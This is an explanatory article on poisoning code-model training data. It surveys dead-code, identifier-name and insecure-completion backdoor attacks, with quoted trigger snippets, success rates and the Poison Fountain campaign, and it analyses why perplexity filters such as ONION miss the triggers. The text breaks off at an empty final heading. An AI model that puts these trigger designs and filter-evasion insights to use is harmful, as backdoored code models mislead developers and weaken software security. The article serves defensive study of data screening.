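# Data poisoning of code-generation training sets and why perplexity-based filters miss it

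## How code models are trained and how their data can be poisoned

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or searches source code. Developers train it on very large collections of source files, mostly from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this openness by adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has labelled data and model poisoning a critical threat to applications built on language models.

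One form of poison is valid code that does nothing. The file containing it still works, so a programmer who tests the file sees nothing wrong, but a model trained on it learns from the extra lines as it does from the rest. Defenders have tried to find such lines with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text.

### Learning from the next token

A tokeniser first cuts each source file into tokens: keywords, brackets, operators, parts of variable names. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the tokens before it. For a snippet *c* made of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, these probabilities multiply:

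$$p(c) = p(t_1)\,p(t_2 \mid t_1)\,p(t_3 \mid t_1 t_2)\cdots p(t_n \mid t_1 \ldots t_{n-1})$$

Training changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. In practice, it minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the whole collection.

Training never compiles or runs the code, so the loss does not depend on what a program does. Each token has the same weight in the loss, whether its line is inside a busy loop or behind a condition that is always false. If a line precedes a particular continuation in enough files, the model lowers its loss by expecting that continuation after that line, even if neither would ever run.

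A model may also train on the same file more than once. *CodeShell Technical Report* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained for five passes over 100 billion tokens of code, so the model would have trained five times on any poisoned file that passed the filters.

### Perplexity

The same probabilities give the measure of surprise. For a sequence of *N* tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

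$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Take the four tokens `return total / count`, with probabilities invented for illustration.

| Token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| `total` | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| `/` | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| `count` | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column sums to 4.159 and averages 1.040, so the perplexity is the exponential of 1.040, or 2.83. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. If the last token had a probability of 0.01 instead, the perplexity would have been 6.32.

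Published perplexity formulas differ in small ways that matter to anyone who reimplements them. Tsai and colleagues sum over *t* + 1 tokens but divide by *t*, which would turn the 2.83 above into 4.00, though the difference is negligible for a long file. *A Lightweight Defense against Code Poisoning Attacks Based on Code Naturalness* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a related quantity, cross-entropy, as the sum without the division, so scores rise with snippet length. The score also depends on the model that computes it, so a threshold tuned on one model does not carry over to another.

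### Where the code comes from

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open dataset from 2026, holds more than 110 terabytes of source code from 224 million GitHub repositories. The version prepared for training keeps 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, from 173 million repositories. The crawler used lists of repositories from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and Software Heritage, a source code archive. *The Energy-Throughput Trade-off in Lossless-Compressed Source Code Storage* (2026) reports that Software Heritage held more than 20 billion files from over 400 million projects in October 2025. Forks, which are copies of other people's repositories, needed at least five stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Other repositories didn't need any stars, and the first few in the dataset's public preview have none.

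Some developers do require a minimum number of GitHub stars. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a crawl that took only repositories with ten or more. This makes an attacker's work somewhat harder, but Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenCoder*, their paper on an openly documented code model, that selecting by stars can reduce the diversity of the data and give a worse result. The daVinci-LLM team also added a ready-made dataset, Nemotron-Pretraining-Code-v1, to its own crawl, and developers who use a third party's dataset also take in anything that party's screening missed.

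After this first and largest stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a task, such as programming questions with their solutions. The same number of poisoned examples makes up a far larger share of this smaller set. A hundred poisoned examples are 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000, but less than 0.00001% of a corpus of several billion files.

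### What the standard filters remove

Most of the files a pipeline discards are exact or near copies of others. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of the files they had collected were exact copies, which a pipeline can detect by comparing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each file. Pipelines usually find near copies with MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of tokens two files share. For the training version of its dataset, Hugging Face groups files whose estimated overlap is 0.7 or more and keeps one per group, preferring the one with the most stars. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep about half of each group, and their pipeline reduced 7.8 billion file records to 3.98 billion.

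Tu and colleagues also removed about 137 million program-generated files, which they found by searching the first 1,000 characters of each file for phrases such as "do not edit".

Developers filter out low-quality code with simple rules, many of which date from the StarCoder models of 2023 and 2024. Hugging Face drops files if fewer than a quarter of their characters are letters or, except in some formats, if their lines average more than 100 characters. *MidTool* (2026) adapts similar rules. Huang and colleagues drop any Python file that a parser cannot turn into a syntax tree. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) also describes running some of the code to check that it behaves plausibly.

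Learned graders are a more recent addition, and *Seed-Coder* (2025) made them central to its pipeline. Tu and colleagues had a language model grade a sample of files from 0 to 10, then trained a small network to predict the grades of the rest. Their threshold of 3 was lenient, keeping 92.26% of Python files.

These filters have little basis for rejecting dead code, meaning code that never runs or whose result is never used. It parses because it is valid, and tests still pass because it changes nothing. Deduplication compares whole files, so it doesn't flag the same two lines pasted into a thousand unrelated files. Tu and colleagues state that their content checks assess "textual usability rather than compilation or semantic correctness", and Hugging Face warns users that The Stack v3 may contain malicious code. Deduplication does provide some accidental protection when an attacker copies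 a popular file and adds a few lines, because a rule that keeps only the most-starred of several near copies will usually discard the poisoned one, but the rule doesn't remove a poisoned file that resembles no other.

### Do any corpora filter code by perplexity?

A few code-model projects filter training data by perplexity, but to improve quality rather than security. Xie and colleagues removed high-perplexity code from the pretraining data of their CodeShell model because they thought such code tends to be poor or confusing. *SynthCoder* (2025) filters fine-tuning data for code completion, discarding the 5% of samples with the highest perplexity and the 5% with the lowest, which the base model presumably already knows.

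Other projects use perplexity less or not at all. Hugging Face lists no perplexity step for The Stack v3, and Tu and colleagues use none when they clean files or later select algorithmic code. Huang and colleagues compute perplexity only on a random sample of files that passed their filters, then inspect the files with the highest and lowest scores to adjust their rules. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) uses a perplexity filter, but the filter relies on a small model of English web text and applies to prose and to documents that mix prose with code. The source code is a separate collection, pruned from an already filtered version of The Stack. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) likewise describes the prevailing filters as rule-based and attributes perplexity filtering to "some studies".

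Someone who receives a code corpus should therefore not assume that it has passed a perplexity filter. Even if it has, a filter on whole files offers little reassurance. Suppose a file of 400 tokens has an average negative log-probability of 1.0, and so a perplexity of 2.72. An attacker inserts 12 tokens that average 3.0, which makes them roughly seven times less probable, on average, than the rest of the file. The file's average rises to 1.058 and its perplexity to 2.88. Ordinary files differ from one another by more than that, so a screener has to score units smaller than the file to find the insertion.

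### The attacker, the defender and the backdoor

Yuan and colleagues use the same threat model as earlier studies of code poisoning. The attacker can place triggers in some of the training examples, for instance by uploading files to GitHub or corrupting a data source, but does not control the training process or the finished model. The defender has a dataset that may contain poisoned examples and wants to remove them before training while losing as little clean data as possible. The defender does not know what the attacker inserted or how often, and so cannot search for a known string or remove a known share of the files.

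Yuan and colleagues allow the defender a few clean samples in the same programming language, either written by a capable model or taken from a trusted open dataset. This assumption is reasonable but carries some risk, since both sources ultimately draw on public code, which could itself be poisoned, although a small sample is short enough for a person to read in full.

The attacker inserts a pattern *t*\*, called the trigger, into some examples and pairs them with an output of the attacker's choosing, called the target behaviour. The developer then trains on both the clean set *D* and the poisoned examples *D*\*. The poisoning rate is the share of poisoned examples in the combined set. If the attack succeeds, the model has a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input and then produces the target behaviour.

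Tsai and colleagues reproduce a short trigger from earlier research:

```python
while random() > 68:
    print("warning")
```

Python's `random()` returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. It can never exceed 68, so the print statement never runs and the loop is effectively dead code. The condition still runs once, which uses up one random number and raises an error if the file has not imported the function, so a test run could expose a careless insertion.

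In the original attack, as Tsai and colleagues describe it, the model predicted names in code. After training on the poisoned examples, it became more likely to predict "create entry" whenever its input contained dead code of this kind. The loop is the trigger, and the wrong name is the target behaviour. A developer who tested the model on ordinary programs would have had little reason to suspect anything, because those programs do not contain the trigger.

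Tsai and colleagues poisoned 5% of the examples in their experiments. That rate is easier to imagine in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because an attacker would need to poison 500 examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, but about 200 million files in a pretraining corpus the size of the one Tu and colleagues built.

### Measuring a filter

Suppose that a filter screens 1,000 files, of which 50 are poisoned, with these invented results:

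| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean files | 95 | 855 | 950 |

**Recall** is the share of poisoned files that the filter flags, here 40 / 50 = 0.80. The **false positive rate** is the share of clean files that it flags, here 95 / 950 = 0.10. **Precision** is the share of flagged files that are poisoned, here 40 / 135 = 0.30. The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.43.

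Recall and the false positive rate describe the filter on each kind of file separately. Precision and F1 depend also on how much poison the dataset contains. With a poisoning rate *r*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r \times \text{recall}}{r \times \text{recall} + (1-r) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

If one file in a thousand is poisoned instead of one in twenty, the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, has a precision of 0.008, so about 992 of every 1,000 files it flags are clean. An F1 score measured at a 5% poisoning rate is therefore a poor guide to how the filter performs when poison is much rarer. The score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A filter that flags every file at a 5% poisoning rate has perfect recall, a precision of 0.05 and an F1 score of about 0.095, so a score near 0.09 at that rate is no better than flagging everything.

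All four measures require a threshold above which the filter flags a file. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen poisoned file higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Tsai and colleagues report F1 and AUROC, while Yuan and colleagues report recall and the false positive rate, so their headline figures cannot be compared directly.

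Localisation accuracy measures how precisely a method picks out the inserted lines in a poisoned file. A filter can correctly flag a poisoned file but base that decision on clean lines. This does no harm if the defender deletes the whole file, but a defender who deletes only the suspicious lines would damage good code and leave the trigger in place.

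## What a filter has to find

Researchers have poisoned code datasets by inserting dead code, changing names and adding examples of insecure code. Each method leaves a different trace, so a filter that finds inserted dead code may miss a changed name. Some of the models they tested predict function names or rank search results and don't generate code, so those results are weaker evidence about code generators.

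### Dead code and method names

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) inserted dead code into the training data of models that predict a function's name from its body.

They tried two kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger is the same snippet in every poisoned method, here the condition `if random() < 0` followed by a command to print "fail". A grammar trigger varies between methods because a small set of rules picks each part of the snippet at random: `if` or `while`, a mathematical function, a comparison that is never true, and a message. The `while random() > 68` loop that Tsai and colleagues reproduce fits these rules.

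The experiments also covered two kinds of target behaviour. With a static target, the model should answer "create entry" whatever the method does. With a dynamic target, it should put "new" in front of the method's correct name. The dynamic target is harder to teach because the model still has to work out the correct name.

The Java training set held about 490,000 methods and the Python set about 408,000, so a 1% poisoning rate meant roughly 4,900 poisoned Java methods. Of the two models, seq2seq reads code as a sequence of tokens and code2seq reads paths through the syntax tree. The table shows how often each poisoned model gave the attacker's answer when a test method contained the trigger. Ranges span the fixed and grammar triggers.

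| Model and language | Static target, 1% poisoned | Static target, 5% poisoned | Dynamic target, 5% poisoned | Dynamic target, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | 97.2–99.9% | 99.9% | 28.2–29.2% | 67.9–69.8% |
| seq2seq, Python | 96.9–97.8% | 99.3–99.4% | 18.3–18.6% | 17.3–17.7% |
| code2seq, Java | 93.6–94.6% | 96.9–97.4% | 26.2–26.3% | 59.0–65.8% |

The static attack was almost always successful, even at a 1% poisoning rate. Randomising the snippet barely weakened the attack, but a screener who searches for one repeated string could miss the randomised version. The dynamic attack was much weaker, and in Python it did not improve when the poisoning rate doubled.

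Tests on clean code would not have exposed any of these backdoors. The seq2seq model for Java had an F1 score of 36.4 for naming clean methods before the attack and between 36.5 and 38.0 after it.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi added poisoned copies of methods that were already in the training set, so near-duplicate removal might have caught some of them.

Other researchers have since widened the range of triggers. *CodePurify* (2024) describes a family of attacks called CodePoisoner, whose triggers include dead code, renamed identifiers and constants rewritten as longer expressions. In another variant, a language model proposes statements to fill a gap in the original code, and a person chooses one as the trigger. Such a statement may look much more natural than a loop about random numbers. The experiments in *CodePurify* leave out this variant because it requires manual work, so a good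 result in those experiments would not show that a filter can find it.

### Dead code and code search

A neural code search engine turns a query and each stored snippet into vectors, then ranks the snippets by how close they are to the query. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues used dead code as a trigger to push chosen snippets up this ranking. They added the trigger to training examples whose descriptions contained the common word "file", so the model learned to associate the word with the trigger.

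To exploit this, an attacker adds the trigger to a faulty snippet that the search engine stores. A developer who searches for file-related code then sees that snippet higher in the results. The trigger itself is harmless, and the harm comes from the code around it, which might fail to close a file or might pass whatever the user types to the operating system.

The fixed trigger imports Python's logging module and then places a logging call inside a loop over `range(0)`, so the call never runs. The import does run, so the trigger is not entirely dead code, but it does not affect the function's result. The grammar version varies the loop's range and the message's severity and text.

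Wan and colleagues used 457,461 Python functions with descriptions, 90% of them for training. In the main experiment, they put the trigger in every training example that mentioned "file", which made up 6.2% of the training set. They then took snippets from the middle of the search results, added the trigger and measured their new positions. In the table, 0% is the top of the list and 100% is the bottom.

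| Model | Average position before | Average position after | Snippets that reached the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 50.4% | 4.4% | 73.0% |
| Transformer | 48.9% | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| CodeBERT | 43.8% | 29.1% | 0.0% |

For queries without the word "file", snippets containing the trigger fell in the rankings instead, to an average position of 82.7% in the recurrent network, so developers making other searches would have been less likely to see them. Overall search quality hardly changed for the transformer and CodeBERT.

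Wan and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a large body of code made CodeBERT more robust. But when they used "data" instead of "file", the fixed trigger moved snippets to an average position of 13.8% in CodeBERT's rankings, although almost none reached the top five.

The effect on the top five also depended heavily on the poisoning rate. With the recurrent network and the word "file", 73.0% of snippets reached the top five at a rate of 6.2%, but only 11.1% did at 4.7% and 0.3% at 1.6%. These results do not show that a filter could defeat the attack by catching a quarter of the poisoned examples. At the lower rates, the training set also contained clean examples that mentioned "file", from which the model learned that the word often appears without the trigger. Filtering out poisoned examples would lower the rate without adding those clean examples.

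### The trace that dead code leaves

These attacks leave a block of about one to three extra lines in a poisoned file. The block is valid code that uses ordinary library functions, but its condition or loop range keeps the main statement from running. An optimising compiler can delete some dead code, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that a leading compiler cannot tell that `sin(x) < -2` is always false.

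Programmers leave unreachable print statements and abandoned branches in their own work, so dead code does not prove that someone has poisoned a file. A filter has to distinguish dead code that an attacker inserted from these innocent leftovers.

In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity could do this. They trained an n-gram model, which predicts each token from only the few tokens before it, on a small number of clean snippets. They then compared the perplexity scores of 20 clean and 20 poisoned snippets with and without their dead code. The difference was −0.267 for the clean snippets and 0.150 for the poisoned ones, so innocent dead code made a snippet more predictable, while inserted dead code made it less predictable. They attribute this to programmers writing dead code to suit its surroundings, whereas an attacker's block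 has little to do with the rest of the function.

This suggests that the two can be told apart, but 20 snippets of each kind are too few to estimate a false positive rate. The comparison also uses averages, while a filter has to classify individual files.

Inserted dead code also leaves a trace across the dataset. In the method-name experiment, thousands of unrelated methods were named "create entry", and all contained a condition that was never true. In the search experiment, the trigger appeared in functions whose descriptions mentioned files. A person reading one example could not see either pattern. Such patterns are also harder to look for in pretraining data, where a file has no separate label or description to compare with its code.

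### Name triggers

Several lines of logging code stand out in a function that is only one or two lines long, so *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a less visible trigger. Its attack, BadCode, adds a short token to a function or variable name, much as a programmer might change `function()` to `function_aux()`. This adds no new lines and doesn't change what the program does.

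Like Wan and colleagues, they wanted to make faulty code rank higher when a query contained a chosen word. In one example, with the token `sh` as the trigger, a snippet with a known security flaw moved from thirteenth to first place for a query about checking web addresses.

They compared BadCode with the two dead-code triggers from the earlier search study, using CodeBERT and CodeT5, another model pretrained on code. They poisoned about 5% to 12% of the training examples, depending on the word. The table gives averages over three words and both models.

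| Trigger | Average position of the snippet |
|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 47.4% |
| Dead code, grammar | 31.4% |
| Dead code, fixed | 27.7% |
| Name token, chosen at random from five | 23.2% |
| Name token, fixed | 11.1% |

Very few of these snippets reached the top five. In a second test, the snippets started in eleventh place, just below the ten results a search page typically shows. BadCode's name trigger, which is smaller than the dead-code trigger, brought 40.1% of them into the top five, compared with 20.8% for dead code.

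BadCode's triggers were also harder for people to spot than grammar-generated dead code. Six computer science students, in two groups, each looked for triggers among 100 snippets, of which 25 were poisoned. One group had learned about backdoors in image models and the other about backdoors in language models. The groups' F1 scores were 0.87 and 0.98 for grammar-generated dead code, but between 0.35 and 0.46 for BadCode, depending on the group and version of the attack. The BadCode scores were close to the 0.40 that a student would have got by flagging every snippet.

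The dead-code scores from this study do not show that manual review would protect a real corpus. The students knew they were looking for triggers and had only a hundred short snippets to read. A reviewer reading a random sample from a corpus of several billion files might never see a poisoned one.

A filter that looks only for dead code will miss a file poisoned by BadCode, because the attack adds a short ending to one identifier, and many programmers add similar endings for ordinary reasons. In their 2025 experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the token `rb` also made code less predictable to an n-gram model, but by a smaller amount than dead code, which has more tokens. The stronger sign of poisoning is that the same ending recurs in functions whose descriptions share a word, and a screener can see this only by comparing many files.

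### Insecure examples for completion models

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, attacked models that suggest how to complete a line of code. They wanted the models to recommend an insecure option at a point where a developer has to make a security decision. They tested three such options:

- ECB, an encryption mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns in them
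- SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections
- a low number of iterations when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

The trigger in this attack is the ordinary code that comes before the choice, such as a call to an encryption library. The developer will type this code in normal work, so the attacker does not need to plant an odd statement in the developer's file.

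Schuster and colleagues tried both data poisoning and model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model directly. Their most dramatic examples, in which a model recommends ECB with 100% confidence in one project, come from model poisoning. No filter on training data could prevent model poisoning, so only the data-poisoning results are relevant to filtering.

The researchers trained models on 2,800 popular Python repositories and at least 800 extra files for each insecure option. One model used GPT-2, an early transformer architecture, and the other, Pythia, was a recurrent network over syntax trees. The table shows how often the insecure option was each model's first suggestion.

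| Model | Insecure option | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-2 | Few iterations | 0.6% | 77.4% |
| Pythia | ECB | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0.0% | 39.5% |

Poisoning did not reduce the models' general accuracy. For code unrelated to the attack, the right completion was among GPT-2's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time before poisoning and between 92.6% and 92.9% after it.

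The researchers also tried to limit the attack to one project by including text typical of that project in the poisoned files. This worked only partly, since GPT-2 suggested ECB first in 49.5% of cases in the targeted projects but also in 22.0% elsewhere. The model's developer might therefore discover the problem by testing the model on unrelated projects.

These poisoned files must parse, but Schuster and colleagues did not require them to work as programs, because nobody runs them during training. Running the code could therefore expose some of them, but not a file with well-made dead code. Together, the 800 files averaged about 180,000 lines, and a single repository of that size would be larger than about 98.5% of the others. However, excluding repositories with more than 180,000 lines would remove about 42% of the code in the training set.

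Perplexity offers little help in detecting insecure options such as SSLv3 and ECB, because real programmers use them. Before any poisoning, GPT-2 gave SSLv3 an average probability of 21.4% and ECB 7.8% at the relevant points, counting only the completions possible there. A 21.4% probability is about as surprising as one choice among five equally likely tokens. Two of the three real projects the researchers examined in detail already misused cryptography in other ways.

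A defender who knows which option the attacker is promoting can search for files that mention it unusually often. Otherwise, the defender has to look for insecure code in general. Later attacks make this harder by disguising the vulnerability or by using a coding style as the trigger.

### Does dead code bias code generators?

Tsai and colleagues warn that dead code can lead models that write code to make "flawed, inefficient, or even malicious code suggestions". As evidence of the attack, they cite the work on method names and on code search, but neither shows a model writing worse code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's models produce only a short method name, and Wan and colleagues' search models reorder existing snippets.

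Early work on these attacks made no firm claims about code completion. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi left it to future work, and Sun and colleagues thought BadCode might apply to it but said its performance there was unclear. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), which covers both kinds of dead-code trigger, again includes method-name prediction among its tasks.

More recent work comes closer to generation but mainly measures how well filters detect poisoned data. Tsai and colleagues inserted dead code into four sets of programming problems with solutions, the kind of data developers use to train and test code generators. All four of their measures evaluate the filter rather than the output of a model trained on the poisoned data. The 2025 study by Sun and colleagues includes data for code repair, in which a model does write code, but its main results are also a detector's recall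 and false positive rates.

Schuster and colleagues therefore provide the clearest measurements of how poisoning changes what a model suggests. They used insecure choices rather than dead code as poison, and put them in places where a developer would expect to make that kind of choice.

Dead code could plausibly affect a generator too, because a generator predicts each token from the preceding context, including any inserted block. The method-name models also work somewhat like generators, producing a name one word at a time. If a model can learn to write "create entry" after a certain kind of loop, it could presumably learn to write an insecure function call.

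The results for dynamic targets suggest that this may be harder than the near-perfect static results imply. Adding one word to an otherwise correct name worked less than 70% of the time, even with 10% of the data poisoned. A harmful suggestion in a real program would also have to fit the code around it, or the developer would notice. But those experiments used small models from 2020, and a more capable model might learn a complicated association more easily.

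A bigger obstacle is getting the trigger into the model's input. In code search, the attacker writes the snippet that contains the trigger and waits for the search engine to store it. With a completion model, the developer writes the input and has no reason to type a loop that can never run. Schuster and colleagues note that an arbitrary trigger would be useless in their own attack because the attacker cannot change what the developer types. Dead code could still work as a trigger if the model reads other people's code, such as a library or a file copied from a public repository. A coding assistant that reads a whole project before making a suggestion would be more exposed than one that reads only the developer's own lines.

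The claim that dead code biases code generators is a plausible extension of results on other tasks. That is reason enough for a screener to look for dead code, especially in a small fine-tuning set. A screener would need more evidence to tell a client how much a dead-code filter will reduce insecure suggestions. Someone would have to train a generator on the same data with and without the filter and compare the code the two models write.

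### Attempts outside the laboratory

In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, a project that aims to use poisoned training data to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", in the words of its website. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the group gives website owners links to hide in their pages, so that programs collecting text for AI companies will follow them and download the poisoned data. A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data consists of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

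Poison Fountain is part of a wider campaign. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make commercial chatbots useless and warns of collateral damage.

The launch shows that people are willing to distribute poisoned code, but not that they have harmed a model. Landymore reports no measurements of its effect and notes that it is unclear how many websites will take part or whether AI companies will easily remove the data. A fair test would have to show that a company collected the files, that they passed its filters, and that the resulting model wrote worse code than it would have without them.

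Unlike the attacks in the research papers, the project has the stated aim of causing general damage, so its files do not need a trigger or a particular target behaviour. The bugs are in code that is meant to look useful, so a filter for dead code would not be expected to flag them. Running the code against tests would be a more direct check, if the files came with tests. The files are also distributed differently, through hidden links on websites other than GitHub. A corpus built only from GitHub repositories would not pick up those links, but a developer who adds code from general web pages could collect the files without seeing where they came from.

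## Scoring token by token, and why it fails on code

Inserted dead code makes a snippet less predictable on average, so a simple test is to remove each token in turn and see whether the rest becomes easier to predict. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) built this test for English sentences in *ONION*. Researchers studying poisoned code have since used ONION as a baseline for their own filters, and it has performed badly.

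### How ONION works

ONION protects a model that is already in use. It cleans each sentence just before the model reads it, in the hope of removing any trigger. For a sentence of *n* words, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the perplexity of the whole sentence, *p*₀, with a language model. Qi and colleagues used GPT-2.
2. Remove word *i* and compute the perplexity of what remains, *p*ᵢ.
3. Subtract to get the word's suspicion score, *f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ.
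4. Put the word back and repeat for every other word.
5. Delete each word whose score is above a threshold, and pass the remaining words to the model.

A word's suspicion score is the amount by which the sentence's perplexity falls when that word is removed. A positive score means the sentence is easier to predict without the word. Scoring a sentence of *n* words takes *n* + 1 perplexity calculations, so the method is slow on long texts.

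The threshold is the only setting. Qi and colleagues tuned it on clean sentences, choosing the lowest value that did not harm the model's accuracy. They suggest zero for a defender who has no clean sentences.

Their example is "I really love cf this 3D movie", where an attacker has inserted the trigger "cf". A language model assigns low probability to "cf" after "love" and to "this" after "cf". Deleting "cf" removes both unlikely transitions and leaves an ordinary sentence, so the word gets a high score.

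### Results on English text

Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five attacks, using film reviews, tweets and news articles. Four inserted individual words, and the fifth inserted a fixed sentence. On average, ONION cut the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points and the models' accuracy on clean text by only 0.99 points. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, Qi and colleagues expected ONION to struggle with triggers that fit their context, replace existing words or change a sentence's structure.

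The ONION paper looks most closely at film reviews with one rare word as the trigger. ONION removed about 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed from poisoned reviews were triggers. Most of the words it removed by mistake were rare. The word "soccer" scored 86.90 in one innocent review, while the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a poisoned one.

Such mistakes did little harm, because a model can usually classify a review with a word missing. They would matter more in screening a training set. ONION left about 71% of the clean reviews untouched, so discarding every text with a flagged word would give a false positive rate of about 29%, even on the kind of text ONION was designed for.

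ONION was less effective against the inserted sentence. In attacks on BERT, an early transformer model, using the film reviews, it reduced the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 40.3%, but that of a sentence trigger only from 100% to 75.6%. A trigger sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" is good English in which each word follows naturally from the one before. A line of dead code is more like this sentence than like the rare word "cf".

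Qi and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which searches for a group of words to delete together. Across the three datasets, this reduced the success of the sentence trigger by an average of 62 points, compared with 38 for ONION. The search took much longer than ONION and usually reduced accuracy on clean text more, and they saw no overall advantage in it. Some of the improvement may have come from deleting more words, but the result is what one would expect if a long trigger has to be removed as a unit.

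### When a token scores above zero

A little algebra shows what a token needs for a positive score. Call the negative natural logarithm of a token's probability its cost, measured in nats. Suppose that a file has *N* tokens with a total cost of *S*. Removing one token takes away its own cost, *c*, but may also change the cost of the remaining tokens by some amount, *d*. The token's score is then:

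$$f = \exp\left(\frac{S}{N}\right) - \exp\left(\frac{S - c + d}{N - 1}\right)$$

This is positive exactly when

$$c - d > \frac{S}{N}$$

The token's own loss, minus any extra loss *d* that removing it causes elsewhere, must be higher than the file's average loss per token. The trigger "cf" easily meets this condition because its own loss is high and *d* is negative, since removing "cf" makes the next word easier to predict.

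Tokens in a line of dead code often fail this condition. In an invented example, a file has 30 clean tokens, each with a surprisal of 1 nat. An attacker inserts a line of ten tokens, of which the first has a surprisal of 6 nats and the others 1 nat each. The 40 tokens now have a total surprisal of 45 nats, so the average is 1.125 and the perplexity is 3.08. The table gives the score for several deletions.

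| What is removed | Remaining cost | Remaining tokens | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 40 | 3.08 | – |
| A middle token of the line, after which the next token costs 4 | 47 | 39 | 3.34 | −0.26 |
| A middle token of the line, with no effect on the next | 44 | 39 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| The first token of the line, after which the next token costs 6 | 44 | 39 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
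| The whole line | 30 | 30 | 2.72 | +0.36 |

**Removing a token breaks the syntax.** Many English words are optional, such as "really" in "I really love this movie", but few tokens in a program are. If a filter deletes the opening bracket from `print("warning")`, the string becomes more surprising to the model because it no longer follows a bracket. In the invented example, this raises the next token's surprisal from 1 to 4 and gives the deleted token a score of −0.26. Under ONION, a negative score indicates that the token belongs in the file, although this one is part of the trigger.

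The beginning of a dead-code line may be hard to predict because nothing in the function requires it, but the rest of the line usually follows the familiar patterns of the programming language. For example, a bracket follows `print`, and a colon follows the condition of a `while` loop. Such a token is more predictable than the file's average token, so it scores below zero even if removing it has no effect on the next token.

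When the filter removes one token of the trigger line, the remaining tokens still disturb the score. The first token has a surprisal of 6 nats, so it seems the most likely to reveal the trigger. But once the filter removes it, the second token starts a line that still doesn't belong there. If the second token's surprisal is now 6 nats too, the score is again −0.01. If it is only 3, the score is +0.22, which is enough to flag the first token. Either way, the other nine tokens stay in the file. Removing the whole line is the only deletion in the table that makes the file more predictable.

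**Harmless rare names score highly.** Programmers make up names for functions, variables and types, and a model may never have seen some of them. Suppose a clean file has 29 tokens with a surprisal of 1 nat each and an unusual type name with a surprisal of 5 nats. The perplexity is 3.11 with the name and 2.72 without it, assuming the other surprisals stay the same, so the name scores +0.39. That is more than any single trigger token in the invented example, and slightly more than the entire inserted line. A threshold high enough to keep the name would also keep the trigger.

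### Does a stronger model help?

A better language model does not necessarily make a better filter, because a model that predicts code well is also less likely to score an unusual token as improbable. Sun and colleagues' 2025 work on KillBadCode, a detector that combines scores from many files, compared two models' responses to `rb`, the short token that the BadCode attack adds to names.

With an n-gram model, `rb` scored an average of 0.0490, about twelve times as high as the next token, `L`, at 0.0039. With CodeBERT, a transformer, `rb` scored only 0.0009, lower than the harmless tokens `Context`, `Map` and `True`. Sun and colleagues call these figures perplexities, but a perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so they are presumably average changes in perplexity.

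Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the file each model uses. An n-gram model uses only a few tokens at a time, so an unfamiliar one disrupts its predictions. A transformer can use the rest of the file, so it is less affected. When they replaced the n-gram model in KillBadCode with CodeLlama, a much larger, transformer-based model, the false positive rate in one test rose from 3.81% to 92.87%.

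This comparison concerns a single token in a name, one that an n-gram model trained on a little clean code would never have seen. It doesn't show that ONION finds dead code better with a small model. When Tsai and colleagues compared two transformers on dead code, the larger one detected poisoned files slightly better, though still poorly.

### Results on code

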